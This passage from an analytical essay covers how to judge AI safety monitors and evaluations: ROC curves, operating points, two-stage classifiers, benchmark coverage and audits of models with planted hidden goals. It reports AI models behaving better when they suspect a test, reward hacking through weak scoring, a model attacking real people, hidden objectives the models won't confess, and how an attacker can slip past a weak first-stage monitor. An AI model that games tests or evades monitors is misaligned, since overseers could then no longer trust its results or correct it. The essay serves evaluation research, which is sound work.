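Neither method covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but operators can keep a frozen copy of the monitor, run each newly discovered attack through it, and record the score. If new attacks mostly score above the threshold or just below it, a score near zero is good evidence that a message contains no attack, even an unfamiliar one. If new attacks often score near zero, such a score is not a reason to trust a message.

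## Why a single operating point can mislead

Biswas and Karne both set their monitors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then reported what the monitors caught. This is common practice, but 1% is only one possible setting. Each threshold gives a monitor a particular catch rate and false-positive rate, a pair called an *operating point*. Reporting one operating point doesn't show how the monitor would do at the others, and a monitor's flags and passes are rarely most trustworthy at the same threshold.

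### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a monitor gives every input a score between 0 and 1. If the threshold is above 1, the monitor flags nothing, so its catch rate and false-positive rate are both 0%. As the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor flags more attacks and more harmless inputs, until it flags everything and both rates are 100%. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and runs from the bottom left corner to the top right.

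The likelihood ratio of a flag, c/f, is the slope of the line on this plot from the bottom left corner to the operating point. The likelihood ratio of a pass, (1 − c)/(1 − f), is the slope of the line from the operating point to the top right corner. Flags are therefore usually most trustworthy near the left edge of the curve, where the first line is steepest, and passes near the top, where the second line is almost flat.

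Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, called the *AUROC*. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an equivalent definition, which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

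The formula doesn't contain a threshold, so monitors with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. For example, a monitor that scores every attack above 94% of harmless inputs and below the other 6% has an AUROC of 0.94. An operator who allows a 5% false alarm rate will catch no attacks, while one who allows 6% will catch them all, and every input that passes will be harmless.

Another monitor could score 88% of attacks above every harmless input but score the other 12% no differently from harmless inputs. Its AUROC would also be 0.94. It could catch 88% of attacks without a false alarm, but a pass would never cut the odds that an input is an attack by more than a factor of about eight, however low the operator set the threshold.

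AUROC also gives most of its weight to settings that nobody would use. Half of the range it covers is false-positive rates above 50%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a more extreme example from network security, where only false-positive rates up to 0.01% may be of interest. In that case, the other 99.99% of the range is irrelevant.

### Two monitors whose curves cross

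Suppose an operator is choosing between two monitors. Monitor A, from the earlier example of a million inputs, caught 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate at 1% false positives | 90% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Catch rate at 20% false positives | 92% | 99.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.10 | 0.00125 |

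A report that gives results only at a 1% false-alarm rate favours A, which misses a third as many attacks as B at that rate. At 20%, a pass from B is 80 times stronger evidence that the input is clean. If a million inputs include 100 attacks, A will miss an average of eight and B an average of 0.1. Lowering A's threshold to move from 1% to 20% isn't worth it, because it produces 20 times as many false alarms and makes a pass hardly any more trustworthy.

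B's 20% setting would also produce about 200,000 false alarms per million inputs. No company could refuse that many harmless requests or pay people to read them. B would suit an operator who can send flagged inputs to a better checker, but not one who has to act on every flag.

AUROC isn't enough to choose between A and B either. If we join the known points with straight lines, A has an AUROC of 0.945 and B has 0.965, so B looks better overall, but an operator limited to 1% false positives should pick A. As *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) points out, a larger area means a better test only if the curves don't cross.

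Monitors of coding agents show a milder version of this trade-off. Felicia and colleagues tried several language models as the judge in LLMJudge. GPT-4.1-mini caught 95% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, while o4-mini caught 88% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. A flag from o4-mini multiplies the odds that an agent has gone rogue by nearly 100, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. But a pass from GPT-4.1-mini divides those odds by about 20, compared with about 8 for o4-mini. Each result is a single operating point, so a different threshold might have made either judge perform more like the other.

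### What privacy researchers learned

Privacy researchers had a similar argument about *membership inference attacks*, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In 2021, most papers on these attacks reported average accuracy or AUROC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* how little these metrics could reveal.

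One simple attack guesses that a record was in a model's training data if the model makes a small error on it. On a set of images, half of them from the training data, the attack was right 60% of the time. It was good at identifying images that were not in the training data, but useless for showing that an image was. Among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, which it rated most likely to be from the training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the largest errors, which it rated least likely, it was right every time.

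Carlini and colleagues also compared two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, which is a serious breach of those users' privacy. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, which is practically worthless. To tell such attacks apart, they recommended reporting the catch rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic scales, where the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes the focus on low false-positive rates as a convention in the field.

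This convention suits claims that an input is an attack. Claims that an input is clean depend on the other end of the curve, where the catch rate approaches 100%, and the usual logarithmic plot squeezes that end into a corner. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic scale would show it properly. Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs already report something closer to what a clean claim needs, commonly the false-positive rate at a 95% catch rate. For a clean claim, an operator might ask for the false-positive rate at a 99.9% catch rate, which would be 20% for Monitor B.

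In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic use a compromise between a single point and the whole curve. They measure the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with those rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In an ordinary AUROC, the two ranges together make up less than a tenth of the area.

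Cunningham and colleagues rejected the catch rate at a single false-positive rate as "too noisy". In a test with 2,000 harmless prompts, for example, a rate of 0.1% allows two false alarms, so the threshold depends on the two or three prompts that happen to score highest. Averaging over a range of false-positive rates reduces this noise, but the average can still hide curves that cross within the range. It also ignores false-positive rates above 10%, including the one at which B is much better than A. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) describes a measure that could help because it counts only the area where the catch rate is above one limit and the false-positive rate is below another.

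### Reasoning before the verdict

Many developers let a language model reason in writing before it decides whether something is harmful. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the model a better monitor. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recognise unsafe prompts and answers, then ran it on nine safety tests with and without reasoning. The monitor's score was the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe" as its verdict.

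Reasoning made the monitor more accurate overall. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe cases with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. At the default threshold, the monitor with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe cases and had a false-positive rate of 15.3%. By these averages, a pass from the monitor with reasoning cuts the odds of harm nearly fourfold at the default threshold, but by only about an eighth at a 1% false-positive rate. Someone who saw only the 1% result would conclude that this monitor's passes were almost worthless.

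The cause seems to be overconfidence. Without reasoning, the model gave many cases intermediate scores, but reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, the model initially scored a harmless prompt as 9% likely to be unsafe, but raised that to 99% by the end of its reasoning. If a monitor makes this mistake on more than 1% of harmless prompts, the operator can reach a 1% false positive rate only by setting the threshold so high that many real attacks also pass.

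Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern in monitors that detect *hallucinations*, here meaning answers that the source documents don't support. For one of these monitors, the curves with and without reasoning cross at a false-positive rate of about 1%. One exception was the reasoning model QwQ-32B on questions about Covid-19, where it caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without, both at 1% false positives. Averaging the scores from the two methods raised this to 79.2%, and on the other hallucination tests the average generally matched, at least roughly, or beat the better method.

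Some operating points may not exist for a given monitor. When the researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate on several safety tests. They attribute this to the coarseness of the scores. For example, if a model gives 3% of harmless prompts its top score of 95, the operator can flag all of them or none, so a 1% false-positive rate isn't possible.

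### High AUROC, few catches

Gao measured how well monitors of this general kind work at a fixed threshold. The monitors combined a model's activations with features of the text. One monitor for high-stakes prompts had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64.2% of these prompts with a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%, and 74.2% with a limit of 10%.

These results look worse than they are, because the actual false-positive rates were only 0.7% and 2.3%. Gao wanted to be 95% confident of staying within each limit but had only 69 low-stakes prompts for setting the threshold. For the 5% limit, this meant placing the threshold at the highest score among those prompts. More low-stakes prompts would have allowed a lower threshold, and the monitor would probably have caught more. By the same calculation as the rule of three, a 5% limit requires at least 59 harmless cases and a 10%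 limit requires 29. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, which a careless report could have presented as a false-positive rate of zero.

Gao also tested monitors designed to predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data. One had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the test fell just short of it.

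A monitor with a higher AUROC can be less useful. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its catch rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual false-positive rate fell. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in jailbreak detectors. In *Beyond AUROC*, they tested four detectors, all of which read a model's internal signals, on twelve families of jailbreak. Even with thresholds set on real users' harmless prompts, a detector could have a high AUROC but a low catch rate on some families. Some detectors also depend on a set of example prompts, and changing the examples to catch more of one family could make a detector catch fewer of the others.

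### The same point at two base rates

An operating point also doesn't show what share of alerts will be correct. At the 8.1% base rate that Felicia and colleagues used, 60% of LLMJudge's alerts are correct. If 0.1% of runs were rogue, only 1.7% of alerts would be correct at the same catch rate and false-positive rate, with nearly 60 false alarms for every rogue run caught.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the false-positive rate comes from six mistakes in 108 clean runs. The 95% interval for the rate is 2.6% to 11.6%, so the share of correct alerts at the lower base rate could be from about 0.8% to 3.6%. A pass still cuts the odds that a run is rogue about twentyfold, so about one in 20,000 passing runs is rogue. If rogue runs are this rare, an operator who stops an agent at every alert will probably want a stricter threshold for alerts, while one who mainly wants trustworthy passes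 may be happy with this one.

### Harmless cases are plentiful and attacks are scarce

A company with a popular chatbot can measure its monitor's false-positive rate precisely, because it has millions of real messages and nearly all of them are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes running a new monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 without blocking anything. The monitor would have refused 0.05% of requests, so even if every refusal had been a mistake, its false-positive rate would have been only about 0.05%.

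Real traffic gives no such easy limit on the miss rate. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 independent attacks with no misses to show that a monitor misses at most 0.1% of attacks, and more than 4,700 if it misses one. Confirming Monitor B's 99.9% catch rate would therefore take far more attacks than most test sets contain.

When a test includes fewer attacks, the miss rate is highly uncertain. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), a detector caught 309 of 311 malicious instructions (99.4%). The 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.2% to 2.3%, so a pass could be ten times stronger evidence that an input is clean at the low end of that range than at the high end. The detector also correctly labelled one of six "suspicious" inputs, and the interval for that rate runs from 3% to 56%.

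This may be partly why researchers like to fix the false-positive rate and report the catch rate. They can set a threshold accurately using harmless cases, then measure how many of the attacks they have it catches. But a claim that an input is clean depends mostly on the miss rate, which they know least well.

Red-team results have the same weakness. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. Its observed discovery rate was almost four times lower. But if the new system were just as easy to break as the old one, red-teamers would find about four vulnerabilities on average, and no more than one about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

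### Clearing first and accusing later

An operator who wants both trustworthy passes and few false alarms can use two thresholds instead of one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest, about 8% in the paper's test, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

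The monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* separates the two jobs more strictly. A probe scores every exchange and can only clear or escalate it. A larger classifier then scores the escalated exchanges, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse. On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. Out of every million, it cleared about 945,000 and escalated about 55,000, and the system would have refused about 500 of those escalated.

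In an earlier version of this system, the developers set the smaller classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks from red-teaming, which limits misses. They set the larger classifier's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which limits false alarms. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described screening their traffic in two stages.

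Monitors A and B show why this works. Suppose B screens a million inputs at its 20% setting and A checks whatever B flags, using its 1% setting. If their mistakes are independent, 100 attacks would produce these averages:

| Outcome | Harmless inputs | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B clears the input | 799,920 | 0.1 | 1 in 8 million |
| B flags it and A clears it | 197,980 | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
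| Both flag it | 2,000 | 90 | 4.3% |

The pair catches almost the same number of attacks as A alone and raises a fifth as many false alarms. In practice, A and B will often flag the same harmless inputs, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

The table also shows that an input that B cleared is about 400 times less likely to be an attack than one that B flagged and A cleared. An operator who records only that an input passed loses this information, so it would be better to record which monitor cleared it.

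Such a system can't catch any attack that the weaker monitor clears, so its catch rate is never higher than that monitor's. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weaker model to classify a prompt as harmless avoids the stronger one. For most traffic, the clean claim depends entirely on the weaker monitor, so testers need to measure its miss rate separately.

A bad first stage can make a good monitor perform much worse. HybridGuard, which Felicia and colleagues also tested, uses StaticGuard's text patterns to decide the cases where they seem confident and sends the rest to LLMJudge. It caught 75.9% of rogue runs with a false-positive rate of 44.4%, far worse than LLMJudge alone on both counts. StaticGuard was often wrong when it seemed confident, and those cases were never passed to LLMJudge. In contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that adding a first stage that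 used little compute could slightly improve on the strong classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes.

### The case for a single operating point

The best argument for reporting one operating point is that a monitor in use has one threshold, and its users never encounter the rest of the curve. As Gao puts it, an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". The operator cares about how many attacks the monitor catches without raising more false alarms than the operator can handle.

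A curve can also make a product look better than it is. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. A software company commissioned the study, which used synthetic messages. For English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless messages perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the service also recommends an action for each message, and for 14.4% of the harmful ones it recommended doing nothing. A better threshold existed, but a customer who followed the recommendations would have missed those messages.

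A report should include the operating point in use, but a threshold keeps the same operating point only while the inputs stay similar. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of them, depending on the language model it monitored. Some of Gao's monitors for AI agents raised false alarms in almost 20% of cases, despite a limit of 10%. The catch rate can change just as much when attackers try something new.

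A single point is also much less useful to someone who hasn't chosen a threshold yet. A vendor doesn't know how many false alarms each customer can tolerate, and a researcher comparing monitors doesn't know whether readers want to catch attacks or confirm that inputs are clean. Both should publish results at more thresholds.

### What should accompany the number

A threshold always reflects a judgement about which mistakes are worse, so a report should state that judgement. Kramár and colleagues do this by weighting each percentage point of error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that look like attacks.

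These weights may seem to treat false alarms as worse than missed attacks, but that depends on the base rate. If b is the share of requests that are attacks, the cost of one missed attack relative to one ordinary false alarm is:

Relative cost of a miss = (5/50) × (1 − b)/b

The weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 10,000 is an attack, but only about ten times as bad if one in 100 is. A reader needs both the weights and the base rate of attacks to decide whether the threshold is reasonable.

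The table lists what a reader needs to judge a monitor, using LLMJudge with GPT-4.1-mini as an example. The intervals and likelihood ratio are calculated from the published results.

| What to report | Why it matters | LLMJudge |
|---|---|---|
| The operating point in use, with intervals | Shows what the monitor does and how well testers know it | Catch rate 95.4% (89.6% to 98.0%), false-positive rate 5.6% (2.6% to 11.6%) |
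| The nearby part of the curve | Shows whether another threshold would be better | Would require results at several levels of the judge's stated confidence |
| The likelihood ratio of a pass | Measures the support for a clean claim | About 0.05 |
| The share of correct flags at several base rates | Shows how many alerts would be false | 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, 1.7% at 0.1% |
| The costs of each mistake | Explains why the threshold is where it is | Stopping a useful agent, or letting a rogue one continue |
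| How the testers chose the threshold, and on what data | Shows whether they fitted it to the test | The judge's own verdict, on types of incident not used in development |
| Results for each kind of attack | Shows whether a good average hides a weakness | Only about 18 rogue runs for each of six kinds |

With 18 runs of one kind, even a perfect score would leave room for a miss rate of up to 15%. Tuzhykov's report handles small samples well. Although the service raised no false alarms about gambling, Tuzhykov used the pessimistic ends of both intervals and reported that as few as 20% of the flags might be correct if 1% of messages are harmful.

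Testers also need to choose the threshold before seeing the test results. If they try every threshold on the test data and report the best, the figures will overstate how well the monitor performs on new inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's threshold on one set of data and tested it on others, including much longer prompts and new kinds of attack. With the threshold unchanged, the probe they selected missed 9% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

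## Whether the test cases represent the cases that matter

Testing Kramár and colleagues' probe on more ordinary attacks could not have shown how often it would miss attacks rewritten as stories, and an upper bound from a clean test is limited in the same way. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when a request comes with a spreadsheet, and always does so then. If a million test prompts without spreadsheets produced no harmful answers, the upper bound would be three in a million, but the model might fail on most requests at an accounting firm. Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption connecting the test prompts to the real ones, a clean test puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use, because all the harm may come from prompts that are very rare in the test and very common outside it.

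One possible *linking assumption* is that no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most k times the harm rate in the test. If 3,000 clean prompts give an upper bound of 0.1% and k is 5, the bound for real use is 0.5%. But real traffic usually includes some kinds of prompt that the test left out completely, and for those we have to allow for the worst. If they make up a share u of the traffic, then:

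Harm rate in use ≤ k × (upper bound from the test) + u

When u is 2%, the bound is 2.5%, and most of that comes from kinds of prompts that nobody tested. Running ten times as many clean prompts of the kinds already tested would lower the bound only to 2.05%.

### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur tried to measure how much benchmarks differ from real use. The study compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of chatbot conversations. It scored the similarity of pairs of prompts by shared words and, separately, by meaning, using a small language model. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

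Using both benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. On two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. People ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax returns, so two real queries picked at random may also have little in common. If the average similarity between real queries is also about 0.05, the benchmark prompts are about as similar to real queries as real queries are to each other. The scores also don't measure whether a model that refuses the benchmark prompts would refuse harmful requests from real users.

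The bigger limitation is that LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary conversations and still closely resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intended. To check whether it does, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur doesn't know of one and thinks researchers should build it before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

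For now, testers mostly have to invent their own attacks. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on which attacks were used to test it.

### Harms that nobody put in the test

Testers also choose which harms to look for. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, discusses studies in which automated red-teaming found more vulnerabilities than human red-teamers, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts these results but objects to the conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary. An automated attacker can search very thoroughly for the harms on a list, but it cannot identify harms missing from that list.

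Other fields have made this mistake even with careful tests. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for those people, but a 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. When Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in the early 1990s, cryptographers had spent about two decades studying the mathematics of secure systems. Almost none of the fraud involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves had exploited badly built systems and careless procedures, which the cryptographers hadn't been testing.

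Gaikwad ran a small experiment to test whether language models have a similar gap. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, received 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Another language model judged whether the answers were safe.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
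| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |

The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.9% from the English result. That bound may be correct for English, but the other five measured rates are all higher.

Gaikwad pooled the other languages, which gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, and calculated that a gap this large from English would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are 75 requests repeated five times. But even the smallest gap, five unsafe answers in Tagalog against none in English, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Grading errors are a more serious worry. For example, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so some of the seven marked unsafe may be the grader's mistakes.

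The experiment also tests a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. It used translations of harms already on an English list, so it found a gap between languages, not a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. The automated pipeline ran on a laptop in about two hours. Automation worked well once a person had decided to look at other languages, which fits Gaikwad's view that people should extend the list and machines should search it.

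Developers without a complete list can still fix new harms as users report them, and Gaikwad agrees that this helps. In late 2023, researchers using other languages got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the time, far more often than in this experiment, though the models and methods differed. But a developer can only fix the harms it hears about, and databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news in English. Gaikwad therefore wants each benchmark to state which languages, countries and uses it leaves out.

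### Training until the tests pass

Even a test with the right cases is weaker evidence if the developer used it to decide when to stop training. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds a fault, and keeps training and retesting the model until it passes. The released model will have passed whether the training removed the fault or only stopped it from showing up on the test.

To see how much this matters, let r be the chance that a round of training really removes the fault, and let s be the chance that a model with the fault passes the test anyway. If a repaired model always passes, then for the first model to pass:

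Chance that it still has the fault = (1 − r)s / (r + (1 − r)s)

As long as r and s stay the same from round to round, the number of failed rounds cancels out. The result then depends on how often a repair works compared with how often a faulty model passes.

| Chance that a repair works | Still faulty after passing, if s is 10% | Still faulty after passing, if s is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
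| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |

Training on the test cases, or on very similar ones, tends to raise s, because the model can learn to behave well in those cases without changing elsewhere. The test's catch rate may therefore fall from 90% when the developer first uses it to a much lower rate by the end of training, without anyone measuring the change.

In 2025, critics raised this problem with Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training, and the critics suspected that it would keep training until the model passed enough of them. They said this could produce a bad model, either one that has learned the test cases as special exceptions or one that has bad goals and hides them when it knows it is being tested.

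Members of the team behind the assessment replied that this was not a good description of what they had done. They used that approach for simple behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, but they hadn't trained the model to pass a fixed set of tests for deception. They also kept inventing new tests, and paid more attention to those that hadn't influenced training. One of them conceded that the same problem can recur with new tests, since a developer could keep training until its best red-teamers stopped finding anything. That person didn't think Anthropic had done much of this with Opus 4, and added that the assessment was never meant to be a safety case.

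Another reply was that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during its development. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, because early snapshots would be worse at hiding them and Anthropic tested those too. It doesn't help much with the worry that a model has learned the test cases as exceptions, because such a model isn't hiding anything and its early failures would look just like the ordinary faults that training is supposed to remove.

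The usual remedy is a test that plays no part in training. If repairs work 30% of the time and s has risen to 80%, a model that passes the old test has a 65% chance of still being faulty. If it then passes a fresh test that catches 90% of faulty models, the chance falls to about 16%. The developer can't do this many times, though, because retraining a failed model until it passes the fresh test makes that test part of the selection too. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access, so that developers can't train on them.

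### Tests that the model recognises

A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, says that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

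A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. We would also need to know how often it considers this during real work. If it does so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicions barely help it tell tests from real work, and it may well behave the same in both. If the rate is only 1%, it can tell them apart very well.

Anthropic's own figure is closer to what matters. For its system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

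The 96% and 43% figures have very different consequences for a low measured rate of bad behaviour. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, and suppose it behaves badly at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others. Then:

Measured rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a test finds unsafe behaviour in 3% of runs. If the model suspects a test in 43% of runs (w), the rate of unsafe behaviour in the other runs (b) can't be higher than 5.3%, because a higher rate would push the total above 3%. If w is 96%, b could be as high as 75%. In the second case, the testers have learned a lot about how the model behaves when it suspects a test but very little about how it behaves otherwise. The model may still be just as safe when it isn't suspicious, and under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

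The low rates measured for Mythos 5.2 correctly describe its behaviour in those tests, but they are weaker evidence about its behaviour in use than the same rates would be for a model without evaluation awareness. How much weaker depends on the difference between a and b, and cheema's main complaint is that the system card offers almost no estimate of that difference. Anthropic had listed among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

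Some researchers have tried to measure the difference by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests for scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they removed passages in which it noted that it was being tested, and fewer when they inserted such passages. The effect was partial, so suspicion of a test wasn't the only reason for the good behaviour.

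*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rough experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The experiment placed the model in a honeypot where it could cheat on a task, with and without an opening line that described the environment as a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

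This work covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The extra line may also have reminded the model that people care about cheating, which would improve its behaviour even if it had already guessed it was being tested. The 34% figure isn't an estimate of cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

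The same post has a more direct example of a low rate that didn't carry over. On a benchmark of honeypots that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system and wasn't built as a honeypot. Peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it had greatly improved only in environments of a recognisable kind.

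Better training and better recognition of tests would both lower the measured rate, which makes it hard to tell whether new models are improving. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests that followed an incident with that model. OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still "low", but describes such assessments as ultimately a matter of "vibes".

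A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't weaken a bad result the way it weakens a good one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test it was taking. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In repeats of the situation, it frequently attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A developer who discounts a failure because the model knew it was being tested should also discount every pass in which it knew.

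### Audits of models with planted faults

Audits can have positive controls too, if testers plant a fault in a model for the auditors to find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated system that grades answers during training, including by exploiting that system's known mistakes. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. The team that failed could only chat with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

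Three successes out of four is promising, but the sample is too small to estimate the catch rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%). The teams' access also seems to have mattered a lot. The training data contained invented documents that described the scoring system's mistakes, so a team that searched the data could find the source of the behaviour. A fault that arose by accident might not leave evidence that is so easy to find.

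All four teams examined the same faulty model, so the experiment didn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden goal in a model without one. That false alarm rate affects how much a clean audit lowers the odds of a hidden goal. If auditors find 75% of hidden goals and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were. If they also raise false alarms on half of all sound models, finding nothing only halves the odds. The teams had to identify the actual goal, which makes a lucky guess unlikely, but auditors of a real model won't have a known answer to check theirs against.

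AuditBench, a 2026 successor that Marks also worked on, has many more models but the same gap. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with various tools. Because every model has a fault, the agent's success rate measures only how often it catches faults. To test whether auditors can also recognise a clean model, the benchmark would need some models that had gone through similar training without acquiring a fault, and the auditors shouldn't know how many.

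The agent found faults more easily in models that had learned them from invented documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour. Extra training not to confess made the faults even harder to find. The catch rate for planted faults therefore depends on how the models were trained, and nobody knows which planted faults are most like the ones that ordinary training might produce.

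### What would justify the link

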